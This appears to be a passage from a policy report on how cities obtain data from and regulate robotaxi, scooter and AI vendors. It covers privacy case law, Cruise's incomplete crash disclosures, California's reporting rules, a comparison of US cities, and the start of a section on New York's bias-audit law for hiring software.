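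Other cities have copied the condition. Metro Nashville's *Shared Urban Mobility Device RFP Data Reqs and Specs* (2021) required scooter companies to provide anonymised trip data in real time and to adopt new versions of MDS within 30 days of notice. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, uses MDS for private commuter shuttles. A second version of MDS also covers taxis and ride-hailing, according to Government Technology's *Open Mobility Foundation Releases Next Generation of MDS*.

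Few cities can demand the same from robotaxis, because few control the permits. NACTO advises cities to ask at least for a map of the service area, the number of cars, the miles driven with and without passengers, incidents, and where trips start and end. It expects companies to share little of this unless a government requires it. Zoning is one source of leverage, since a city can ask for data when it approves a charging depot. A company could object that its trip records have little to do with whether a depot suits the neighbourhood, so a city would be safest asking about the traffic the depot creates. Without company data, a city has to rely on residents' complaints, street cameras and police crash forms with a box for robotaxis.

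### Working out how far robotaxis drive empty

Suppose a robotaxi drives two miles while it waits for a request, one mile to collect a passenger and four miles with the passenger on board. Three of its seven miles, or 43%, are empty. A city can't calculate that share without knowing what the car was doing between trips.

California can do it for Waymo because the state's utilities commission requires robotaxi companies to report their miles in those three categories. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) adds up the reports from August 2023 to December 2025. Waymo's cars drove about 86 million miles on nearly 14 million trips and carried a passenger for 54% of that distance, which left about 40 million miles empty. The empty share was 64% in the first month and fell as the service grew, but has stayed around 43 to 45% since mid-2025.

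Whether that is bad depends on what Waymo is compared with. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo Traffic* (2026) covers a report that puts Waymo in California at 0.71 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, against 0.49 for Uber and Lyft in New York, or about 42% and 33% of all miles. But New York is much denser than most of California, so a driver there is probably closer to the next passenger. Abdelhalim cites an earlier estimate that ordinary ride-hailing cars drive more than 40% of their miles without a passenger, which would make Waymo only slightly worse. A fair test would compare both kinds of car in the same city and month.

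California's public figures aren't detailed enough for that test. They are monthly totals for the whole state, so they don't show whether the empty miles were in central San Francisco at rush hour or on quiet roads at 3 a.m. The companies have claimed confidentiality over much of the rest, and Abdelhalim describes the published reports as "highly redacted". A city that wanted to charge for empty miles downtown, or limit them, would need records by area and hour.

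### How much may a city demand?

Detailed trip records can reveal a lot about people. ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, gives the example of a scooter trip that begins at a home and ends at a therapist's office. Someone who knows who lives in the home can guess who the rider was. In 2014 New York City released records of 173 million taxi trips after a public records request. The city had scrambled the taxis' licence numbers, but a software developer unscrambled them within hours, and others matched trips to photographs of celebrities getting into cabs.

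Justin Sanchez, who rode scooters in Los Angeles, sued the city over MDS. He argued that collecting the data was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, because the city could combine it with other records to work out who went where. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim in *Justin Sanchez v. Ladot* (2022). The judges relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. Sanchez knew that the company had to track his ride to charge him. The judges also reasoned that the data followed a scooter, which a different person might rent an hour later, and could not identify him without other information. They compared the data to what a taxi passenger reveals to the driver, which suggests that the same reasoning would cover robotaxis.

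According to ZwillGen's *Administrative Requirement for E-Scooter Location Records Not a Fourth Amendment Search* (2022), the ruling leaves open whether police need a warrant to get one customer's past trips. Sanchez also relied on a California privacy statute, which the state's attorney general can enforce, but the court held only that he could not sue under it himself.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) has weakened the main argument of the Sanchez ruling. Police investigating a robbery had obtained two hours of a suspect's phone location data from Google. The Court held in June that this was a search, and that people don't give up their privacy just by using ordinary phone apps. Scooter riders and robotaxi passengers also book through an app. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the decision casts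 serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information. The Sanchez ruling's other reasons still hold, since a scooter doesn't follow its rider home and into the bedroom as a phone does. Even if collecting MDS data is a search, a court could find it reasonable, as the trial judge in Sanchez's case did.

Companies have rights in their own records. In 2018 New York City passed a law requiring Airbnb and similar platforms to report every short-term rental in the city each month, with the host's name, address, phone number and earnings. Mayor Bill de Blasio defended it as a way to stop landlords from creating "de facto hotels" (Fortune, *Airbnb Wins Preliminary Ruling Blocking NYC Demand for Data*, 2019). In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y* (2019), U.S. District Judge Paul Engelmayer blocked the law before it took effect.

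He found that the law was probably an unreasonable search of the platforms' business records. It covered every listing, whether or not anyone suspected it of breaking the rules, and had no end date. In 2016 it would have covered more than 700,000 bookings. The law also gave platforms no chance to challenge a demand before a neutral decision-maker ahead of the monthly deadline. On the city's first reading of the law, fines for 2016 could have exceeded $1 billion. The city argued that it needed the data to find illegal rentals, but it had previously sent the two platforms only 15 targeted demands, so it could hardly show that such demands didn't work.

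The city and Airbnb settled. The Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice's *Testimony Delivered Before the City Council’s Committee on Housing and Buildings* describes a replacement law that would require quarterly reports only on listings that were booked for at least five nights in the quarter and either offered a whole home or took three or more guests. New York later reduced its reliance on bulk data. Under the Mayor's Office of Special Enforcement's *Registration Law*, hosts must register with the city, and platforms may not process bookings for anyone who hasn't. The platform checks each host against the city's system, so the city no longer has to search all bookings to find illegal ones.

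The two cases are easy to reconcile because Sanchez was a customer complaining about records a company held, while Airbnb was defending its own records. Los Angeles was also granting permission to use its pavements, and Airbnb didn't need such permission. A city that makes data a condition of a permit should still ask only for what it will use, and let the company contest a demand before fining it.

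Such limits would also address most of the privacy objection. To clear a blocked pavement, a city needs to know where the scooters are now, but not where anyone rode. To measure congestion, it needs hourly totals by district, which the company can calculate itself. The city would then have to trust the company's figures, so it might want the right to inspect a sample of the trips. Trade secrets should be treated similarly. Engelmayer accepted that platforms have a good commercial reason to hide customer lists and prices from rivals. But a competitor would learn little from total miles and the share driven empty, especially after a delay of a few months.

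### Cruise and the missing footage

Reports from companies are useful only if the companies tell the truth. California learned this from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. In August 2023 the state's utilities commission let Cruise run a paid service in San Francisco at all hours. Within days its cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at junctions and collided with a fire engine. At the time, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

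On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and showed them video of the crash. The DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the video and received it ten days after the meeting. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented what they could do. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by the company later found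 that staff had meant to play all of it, that poor internet connections had interfered in some meetings, and that staff who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it.

Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days after the suspension, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 the company paid $112,500 to the utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted filing a false report with the federal government. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension was probably not the only reason. Still, the fines came to about $2.1 million, which a company of that size could easily afford, while losing the permit took away its business in the city where it was best established.

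The DMV enforced the duty to disclose without examining Cruise's software. It needed only the full video and someone outside the company who knew that the version it had been shown left out the dragging. If no other agency had known about the dragging, the DMV might have accepted the shorter version. Outsiders could see this crash, and firefighters had to free the woman from under the car, but nobody outside the company could have known that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. An agency that can't inspect the model can therefore punish a company for hiding events that outsiders can see, but it will rarely catch one that hides what happened inside the system.

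The severity of the punishment also affects whether companies report honestly. In October 2021 a test car belonging to Pony.ai, a Chinese-American company, hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Pony.ai reported the crash and corrected the fault at once, but the DMV still withdrew its driverless permit. If a company loses its permit whether its report is honest or misleading, it has less reason to be honest. Regulators would do better to reserve the harshest penalty for concealment and use partial restrictions, like the one on Waymo's freeway driving, for crashes.

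### What California collects now

The DMV proposed new reporting rules in April 2025 and adopted them a year later. The main changes appear in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

| Record | Before April 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Required only from companies testing cars, though others reported too | Required from all companies, even if federal reporting ends |
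| Human takeovers ("disengagements") | Yearly, from companies testing cars | Dropped |
| Cars stuck in traffic lanes | Not required | Required from all companies |
| Hard braking | Not required | Required from companies testing cars |
| Failures of the driving system | Only as part of the takeover reports | Required from all companies |
| Total miles | Test miles, yearly | Required from all companies |

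Dropping the takeover reports was sensible, because companies decided when a human needed to step in, and a cautious company could look worse than a reckless one. The new records describe events on the road. When a car gets stuck, the company must report how long the car blocked the lane, whether it obstructed an emergency vehicle and whether it had stopped on rail tracks. The DMV had previously learned of such cases only from social media and the news.

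The new rule counts a car as stuck if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely, which may still leave out many cases. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved. One call was on hold for 53 minutes. But the cars eventually finished their trips, so many of those stops might not count. SFCTA (2026), San Francisco's county transport authority, has advised on a federal bill that would make companies publish their driverless miles and incidents such as unplanned stops. Cities could then see the figures without asking the state.

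Even complete reports can't explain why a car behaved as it did. Pony.ai's crash report would have shown that the car hit a divider, but the cause was a tiny rounding error, which made the software treat the car's position as lost and shut down. The car crashed within two and a half seconds. Only someone with access to the code could have found the error. A hard-braking report includes what the car's software detected, which helps, but an engineer would still have to work out whether the braking was a mistake or was needed to avoid hitting someone. Similarly, New York City's published audits of hiring software show differences between groups without explaining them. Reports are useful for identifying which events to ask about, but the regulator still has to get the answers from the company.

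### Barring vendors from training on public data

A city that buys a chatbot for building permits gives the vendor applicants' names, addresses and questions. If the vendor trains a model on them, the model might repeat some of those details to other customers. The city would also be giving away valuable data without getting anything in return. The GovAI Coalition's Vendor Agreement can forbid such training, as GSA's draft clause would have done for federal contractors.

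If a contract bans only training on residents' data, the vendor might still keep it to test its next product, let staff read conversations to improve the service, or remove the names and treat what is left as its own. A careful clause covers everything residents type, everything the system produces and any data derived from either. It bars every use except providing the service, binds the company that supplies the underlying model, and requires deletion when the contract ends. But it can't cover records that the city has already published or must release to anyone who asks.

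If the city bans the vendor from using the data at all, the vendor can't learn from its chatbot's mistakes and so can't easily correct them. The city could instead let the vendor use the data to improve only the city's version of the chatbot.

Breaches of these clauses are very hard to detect. A city can't tell from a chatbot's answers whether someone trained it on the city's records, unless the model repeats one. Once a model has been trained on data, nobody can reliably remove that data's influence. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete entire models built with improperly obtained data, including a photo app's facial recognition models in 2021. A contract could require the same, though a large developer would be unlikely to agree to destroy its main model over one city's records. Keeping sensitive records on government-controlled computers and running the vendor's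 software there is safer than relying on the vendor's promise.

### Eye scans as a bargaining asset

Data gives its holder bargaining power when a developer needs it and can't get it elsewhere. In 2016 Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, part of Britain's National Health Service, agreed to share about a million anonymised eye scans with DeepMind, Google's AI company, for research on detecting eye disease. By 2018 DeepMind had a system that matched leading specialists in deciding which patients needed urgent referral.

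In return, Moorfields was to have free use of the software at all its sites for five years if the software passed clinical trials and regulators approved it. The hospital also kept the database that DeepMind had cleaned and labelled, which its researchers could use at once. Moorfields remained free to use its scans for other projects, which an exclusive deal with DeepMind could have prevented. In 2023, researchers there and at University College London released their own model, trained on 1.6 million eye images, mostly from Moorfields patients.

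Another London hospital trust, the Royal Free, handled its records much less carefully. In 2015 it gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients for an app that warned doctors of kidney injury. Britain's data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the trust had broken the law, partly because it had not properly told patients. The ruling was against the trust, not DeepMind, so a public body that offers its records as part of a deal takes on much of the legal risk.

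Most cities have nothing comparable to offer. Developers can already download planning decisions and council minutes, and they probably don't need a town's parking records. Health services, tax offices and school systems hold records that companies can't find anywhere else. But people usually had no choice about handing over this information, so the government has a duty to protect the records as well as a reason to bargain with them.

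## How have US cities fared with and without a say over robotaxis?

US states differ in how much say they give cities over robotaxis, so comparing cities provides a rough natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher sort places into groups. Austin and Nashville have no authority over the cars. San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego can raise objections with state agencies, which then decide. Minneapolis, Portland, Washington, Boston and New York have been writing their own rules or relying on older ones that keep driverless services out.

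Pickar (2026), in *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis*, counted 12 US cities with robotaxis on their streets in July 2026, none of which had the power to regulate the cars. The cities with some authority had no driverless service. So no US city has yet set the terms for robotaxis that already carry its residents.

| City | Say over robotaxis | Waymo's driverless service | What the city has obtained |
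|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | None | Since March 2025 | No binding conditions or data |
| Nashville | None | Announced for 2026 | No binding conditions or data |
| San Francisco | Can object to the state | Paid rides since August 2023 | Emergency powers under state law |
| Los Angeles | Can object to the state | Open to everyone since November 2024 | Emergency powers under state law; regular meetings with Waymo |
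| San Diego | Can object to the state | State approval in August 2026 | Emergency powers under state law |
| Minneapolis | Legally unclear | None; tests with drivers | Nothing, after the mayor vetoed the council's rules |
| Portland | Permit rules from 2018, which the state could override | None; mapping with drivers | Caps, fees and data rules under discussion |
| Washington, D.C. | Makes its own law, subject to Congress | None | Nothing, after a council committee rejected a bill |
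| Boston | Unsettled | None | Rules still under discussion in July 2026 |
| New York | City and state must both approve tests | None | A test with staff at the wheel |

### Austin and Nashville

Austin got robotaxis early and had no say in the decision. Cruise was carrying passengers there by September 2023, when about 20 of its cars jammed a street near the University of Texas one night. Waymo opened its service through Uber's app in March 2025. City staff can log and publish complaints, but they can't make a company change anything.

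The weakness of that position became clear in autumn 2025, when Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, by the Austin school district's count. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Waymo refused and said it was fixing the software. It filed a recall with NHTSA in December, but the district reported more violations afterwards. Federal crash investigators opened their own inquiry in January 2026.

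Texas had little power to intervene at the time. A law passed in 2025 lets the state's Department of Motor Vehicles authorise and suspend driverless operators, but it gives cities no part in the process. California's DMV, by contrast, took six days to bar Waymo from the freeways. Neither San Francisco nor Austin could have ordered such a restriction, so the responses differed because California had an active state regulator.

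Nashville has a much shorter record. Waymo announced in September 2025 that it would open there in 2026 with Lyft, and Tennessee law left the city no way to refuse or set terms. The city can require scooter companies to send it trip data in real time because it controls their permits, but it cannot require the same of robotaxi companies.

### How California handles a protest

After California's DMV approves a company's cars, the company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge for driverless rides. The CPUC regulates passenger carriers and checks the company's passenger safety plan, which covers things like how riders find the right car, how they reach a human for help and what the company does if someone threatens them.

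The commission first approved Waymo's driverless service in August 2023, eight months after the company applied and over the objections of San Francisco officials. The city's attorney went to court to overturn the decision, but Waymo's approval has remained in force. For each expansion since then, Waymo has needed only to file a revised safety plan, which the commission's staff can approve if it fits the existing rules. Staff took six weeks to approve the Los Angeles expansion in 2024 and eight weeks for San José in 2025. Local officials asked the commissioners to review the Los Angeles decision, and the commissioners upheld it.

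The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes how the commission handled objections to robotaxis in San Diego. The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the buses and trolleys and regulates taxis, feared that stalled cars would block its trolley tracks, as they had blocked streets in San Francisco. It also expected robotaxis to harm the taxi trade and argued that cities and counties should have a say in whether robotaxis come at all. A committee of its taxi advisers filed a second protest, mostly about jobs.

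Staff rejected both protests because neither raised grounds the procedure allows. A protest can, for example, point out an error in the company's figures or a breach of a commission order, but it can't reopen a policy the commission has already settled. Staff directed the road safety complaints to the DMV, and those about competition and local control to a separate rulemaking on statewide robotaxi policy. Waymo had argued that the commission considered local vetoes years ago and declined to create a patchwork of local rules.

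Staff seem to have applied the rules correctly, but as a result a city cannot affect the decision that matters to it. A rulemaking may take years, and by the time it ends the cars will be on the streets.

The protests may have had some indirect effect. In May the staff asked Waymo for more information on two subjects, including how it protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego had raised that issue, although the San Francisco power cut may have been reason enough to ask. The approval came on 14 August after six and a half months, far longer than the earlier expansions took. The San Diego City Council called for more safeguards a month after the state's approval (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*).

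### What Los Angeles gets by asking

Los Angeles has relied on goodwill in dealing with Waymo. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation's *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that Waymo had more than 500 cars there by September 2025, covering about 120 square miles. The mayor had set up a working group in which transport, police, fire and airport officials met with the company. City staff passed on incident reports, told Waymo about road closures and special events, and asked it to keep its cars out of certain areas.

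Waymo acknowledged the requests, but the department could not confirm that the company had fully complied. Staff also asked companies several times for trip records, including where each ride starts and ends, how long cars sit idle and whether they keep to the speed limit. The city already runs a system that could receive these records, because it uses the Mobility Data Specification for its taxi permits. But the city can't require robotaxi companies to use that system, and in 2025 it was still hoping for a voluntary pilot.

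The department was worried about the 2028 Olympics, when it will have to close streets around more than 80 venues. It did not know whether companies would obey even temporary restrictions without a change in state law. Waymo has good reason to cooperate during the Games, since a car stuck on the marathon course would embarrass it worldwide, but a smaller company with less to lose might not.

### The withdrawal of SB 915

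In 2024 State Senator Dave Cortese, a Democrat from San José, tried to give cities the power they wanted through Senate Bill 915, which would have let them restrict how many robotaxis could operate, where they could charge for rides and at what times, according to Government Technology's *California Approves Waymo's Expansion Beyond San Francisco*. The bill reached the Assembly's transportation committee, which wanted to remove what Cortese called its "essential element of local control", and he withdrew it before the hearing. He planned to bring it back the next year, but in September 2025 Los Angeles reported that it still had no power to permit robotaxi companies.

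The industry objected that neighbouring cities might impose different rules, but the bill covered only cities with more than 250,000 people, according to the Los Angeles department's summary. In Los Angeles County, it would have applied to only two of the 88 cities, Los Angeles and Long Beach, and a robotaxi company can manage two sets of rules.

The strongest argument for the bill came from David Canepa, a supervisor in San Mateo County, south of San Francisco. He said officials there had "not heard a peep from Waymo" about its plans, and that the bill would have forced companies to talk to them. Los Angeles got its working group partly because it is a huge market and its mayor can get a company's attention. Smaller places can't count on that, but most of them would have gained nothing from the bill because of its 250,000-person threshold.

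### San Francisco's power cut and the Fourth of July

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, roughly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. So many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind, and cars waited in the road. This caused the nearly 1,600 long stops and the 53-minute hold on a dispatcher's call described earlier.

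Waymo later said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings probably went well. It paused the service that evening and promised a software update. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked him to take the cars off the road. The call worked, but a city shouldn't have to depend on its mayor being able to reach a company's chief executive. SFCTA, the county transport authority, reports that a member of its board called for a hearing on how Waymo and the electricity company had performed.

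On the Fourth of July 2026, robotaxis again contributed to traffic jams in San Francisco, and some ran out of charge in the street. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that by the end of the month Mayor Lurie had endorsed a federal bill on robotaxis and emergency responders. Lurie had come into office promoting Waymo as a sign of the city's success, so his support for the bill was more telling than another sceptic's complaint. It also shows that a Californian city has to go as far as Congress for help with cars on its own streets.

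In another power cut, California's new emergency orders would do little for a car that had already stopped and was waiting for a remote worker's answer.

SFCTA had already adopted a conceptual framework for performance-based permits, which would let a company expand in steps if its record on the road was good enough. For example, a regulator might allow 200 more cars only if the existing fleet had rarely blocked a lane or a fire engine over its last few million miles. The CPUC's staff, by contrast, check whether Waymo's safety plan contains what the rules require. Under a performance rule, the December stops would have counted directly against the next expansion.

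Such a permit needs reliable records of stalls and blocked vehicles, which is why the authority has also lobbied for better reporting. It also needs thresholds, which are hard to choose because strict ones could freeze a service that is safe overall after one bad night, while lax ones won't stop anyone. Still, the idea suits a regulator that can't inspect the driving software, and the state could adopt it without giving any city a veto.

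### Cities that tried to write their own rules

On 1 October 2026 the Minneapolis city council approved an ordinance requiring a human safety monitor in every driverless taxi. The rule would have started in October 2027 and required monitors to have a driving licence and be paid at least the minimum wage, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, which his spokesperson called "a back door ban, and a bait for the state" to override the city. On 15 October the council's 7 to 5 vote to override the veto fell two short of the nine votes needed, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* and MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

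Frey was right about the economics. A company that has to pay a person to sit in every car loses the main saving from removing the driver, so few would launch on those terms. Supporters said fairly openly that they wanted to protect thousands of drivers' jobs. But the veto didn't bring a robotaxi service to Minneapolis. The Minnesota legislature had failed to pass a robotaxi law in the spring, and it was unclear whether cities could legally act without one. Waymo has tested in the city since last winter with people at the wheel, and has no customers there.

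Next door, St. Paul asked its planning commission to study robotaxis and suggest rules on safety, data and workers. Council president Rebecca Noecker said the city had "breathing room" to do this before a company arrived (MPR News, *Driverless vehicles, rideshares like Waymo, could see regulation in St. Paul*, 2026).

Washington, DC tried to set terms for robotaxi companies without banning any of them. The bill introduced in May 2026 would have charged $1 million to apply, $5 million for a permit and 15 cents per mile. Rogers (2026), in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, describes the version of 9 November, which cut the application fee to $15,000, replaced the permit charge with $750 per car and halved the mileage fee to 7.5 cents. It also set stricter fleet limits of 200 cars per operator and 800 citywide, and exceeding them would have required a new law.

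In return, operators would have had to report serious crashes within 12 hours, spread their cars fairly across the city's eight wards and add wheelchair-accessible vehicles by 2032. The transport department could have ordered a dangerous service to stop immediately. Rideshare drivers would have gained the right to bargain collectively, and half the fees left after running costs would have gone to public transport. But if the department missed its deadline on an application, the company would have been approved automatically, just as a British council is treated as consenting if it doesn't reply.

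The committee rejected the bill on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*), two days after its chair, Charles Allen, unveiled the new version. The local Teamsters union had campaigned against even the costlier original. Waymo had planned to open in Washington in 2026. Rogers estimated that even if the bill had passed, paid service would probably not have started before 2028, because of budget approval, congressional review and 75,000 miles of required local testing. The city still requires a driver, and has neither the service nor the bill's conditions.

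In July a Portland council committee discussed updating the city's 2018 permit rules with fleet caps, limits on where robotaxis can pick up passengers, mandatory data-sharing and fees, some of which would pay to retrain drivers. One councillor preferred a ban. Most of the committee was more concerned about the state legislature, which meets in 2027 and could override the city. Oregon lawmakers had failed to pass a robotaxi bill in their last session, and the committee wanted city rules in force before they tried again. It planned to send the rules to the full council in the autumn.

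New York has used its power mainly to keep robotaxis out. Companies need approval from both the city and the state to test autonomous vehicles in the city, which in 2025 gave Waymo a six-month permit for tests with a specialist at the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial pilots outside the city, but she withdrew the plan a month later. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes the block to politics rather than technology, and names Mayor Mamdani, labour unions and the taxi lobby. In September a group backed by Waymo began a new campaign in the state capital, whose supporters include a former head of New York's DMV, according to *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026).

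Even New York's permit rule has a gap, because it depends on what a company calls its system. Tesla has been driving its Cybercabs around the city with a person at the wheel and a "supervised" system that can drive the car. The city's transport department says this isn't autonomous testing, so Tesla needs no permit. Tesla also didn't tell the department it was coming (Khalifeh 2026, *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*).

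Boston had early success with small steps. In 2017 it let nuTonomy test self-driving cars, with drivers aboard, in a single industrial park, and it opened more streets as the tests went on. These tests have not led to a settled policy on commercial services. Councillors proposed in 2025 that every driverless car carry a human safety operator, and in July 2026 Pickar listed Boston among the cities still trying to pass rules.

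### What a year's delay might cost

The main drawback of keeping robotaxis out is that they might have prevented some crashes. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, too many miles for luck to explain so large a difference. But Waymo produced the analysis itself, and the comparison group includes people who drive drunk, tired or badly, while many robotaxi rides replace trips with professional drivers.

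In July 2026, a Hunter College team led by Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles. The team retracted the report after Waymo pointed out serious errors. The corrected report found that Waymo's cars had 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, according to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. Schwartz is a leading sceptic of the cars, so the corrected figures are useful evidence that the safety benefit is real, though Waymo's driving elsewhere may not predict its record in New York traffic.

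By a rough calculation, delaying a fleet of 500 robotaxis by a year would lead to about 66 more injury crashes. Waymo's Los Angeles fleet was about that size in 2025. If each car drives 40,000 miles a year, the fleet covers 20 million miles. Ordinary drivers would have about 80 injury crashes over that distance, assuming four per million miles, which is close to the benchmark in Waymo's own comparisons. Robotaxis with 82% fewer would have about 14.

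The corrected Hunter figure gives a smaller number. If 14 crashes is 62% fewer than for-hire drivers would have, those drivers would have about 38, and the delay would lead to 24 more crashes. An injury crash in the United States hurts about 1.4 people on average, so the delay would lead to roughly 35 to 90 more people being hurt each year, most of them with minor injuries. One company's fleet of 200 cars, the most that Washington's bill would have allowed each operator, would prevent about 15 to 35 injuries a year.

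Several things could push the real number lower. Robotaxis drive many miles empty, which adds miles to the road even when the ride replaces a trip in the passenger's own car. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus or walked, the ride adds risk to the streets. A new service also starts small, although a late start also delays the larger fleet of later years. Deaths are even harder to estimate. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, and at that rate one death would be expected about every four years for a fleet of 500 cars.

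Injuries on this scale are a good reason to avoid needless delay, but they don't rule out a short delay that wins lasting conditions. New York has around 50,000 traffic injuries a year, so a few hundred robotaxis would barely change its total. The difference would grow with a larger fleet or years of refusal. On these numbers, Washington's bill looks like a reasonable trade, because it would have let a limited service begin with crash reports, fees and a power to stop it. Some of the fees would have gone to retraining drivers who lost work. Rejecting the bill meant accepting the harm of delay without gaining these conditions.

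### Reading the comparison with care

The cities in the table differ in much besides their powers, so the table doesn't establish that local power keeps robotaxis out. Waymo chose its early markets partly for their warm weather and wide roads, and Boston and Minneapolis have neither. States such as Texas took power from their cities because they wanted the industry, and they would probably have attracted it anyway. In Minneapolis the obstacle is the lack of a state law, not a city rule, and Axios lists six other states where robotaxi bills have failed.

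The comparison also can't show whether local rules make the cars safer, because five of the ten cities have no driverless service and the other five have no local rules. Waymo runs much the same software everywhere, so its crash rate probably depends more on the streets than on which government issues the permit. Complaints are a poor guide to safety too. San Francisco has the longest list of incidents partly because its fire department records them and the city has had the cars longest.

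Portland could provide the missing case. If its council adopts caps and data rules before the legislature meets in 2027, and the legislature leaves them in place, Waymo will have to decide whether to open on the city's terms.

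## What did New York City's audit law for hiring software achieve?

New York City has authority over employers that use hiring software because they fill jobs in the city, whereas Austin and San Francisco have little or no authority over the robotaxis on their streets. In late 2021, New York's council passed Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. No higher government has blocked the law, so its record shows what a city can do by regulating how AI is used when it has the legal power to do so.

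### What the law requires, and from whom

The law covers software that scores, classifies or ranks candidates for jobs or promotions, if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase in final rules adopted in April 2023, after two drafts and a hearing on each (DCWP 2023). The rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer whose recruiters give a software score the same weight as a CV is therefore exempt, even if the score helps to reject many people.

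An employer that uses a covered tool must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year, and must post a summary of the results on its website. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP's page on the law, the employer must also tell candidates in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates may ask for a different process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

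Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant. An employer that broke one rule every day for a year could owe up to $547,500 if the city counted one violation a day, and many times that if it counted each applicant as a separate violation.

The law places no duties on the vendors of hiring software. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since the companies that build the software are unlikely to be based in New York. Employment law also usually regulates whoever makes the hiring decision, which is the employer.

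### The impact ratio

The law's central measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software selects 60 men and 30 women for interviews.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 30 | 20% | 0.67 |

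The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group, so the ratio for women is 20% divided by 30%, or 0.67. Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. The software would have had to select 36 women, six more than it did, to reach 0.8.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose software has a ratio of 0.67 must publish the number, and can then keep using the software without breaking this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The council was relying on applicants to avoid employers that published low ratios, and on employers to press vendors for fairer tools.

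Some tools score each candidate and leave the employer to decide who goes through. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which can miss a gap among the candidates the employer selects. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of scorers, men and women could be equally likely to score above the median while nearly everyone in the top 5% is a man.

Combining results for different jobs can also hide a gap between groups. A tool might select 40 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants for engineering jobs, and the reverse for customer service jobs. Overall it would select 60 of 200 from each group, a perfect ratio of 1, while steering Black applicants away from the engineering jobs. The problem is more than theoretical. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of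 how hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

The audits also cover only sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, so they don't test for bias against older or disabled applicants. Nobody has to publish impact ratios for human recruiters, so an applicant who reads that a tool's ratio was 0.67 can't tell whether a human recruiter would have done better or worse.

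### Looking for the audits

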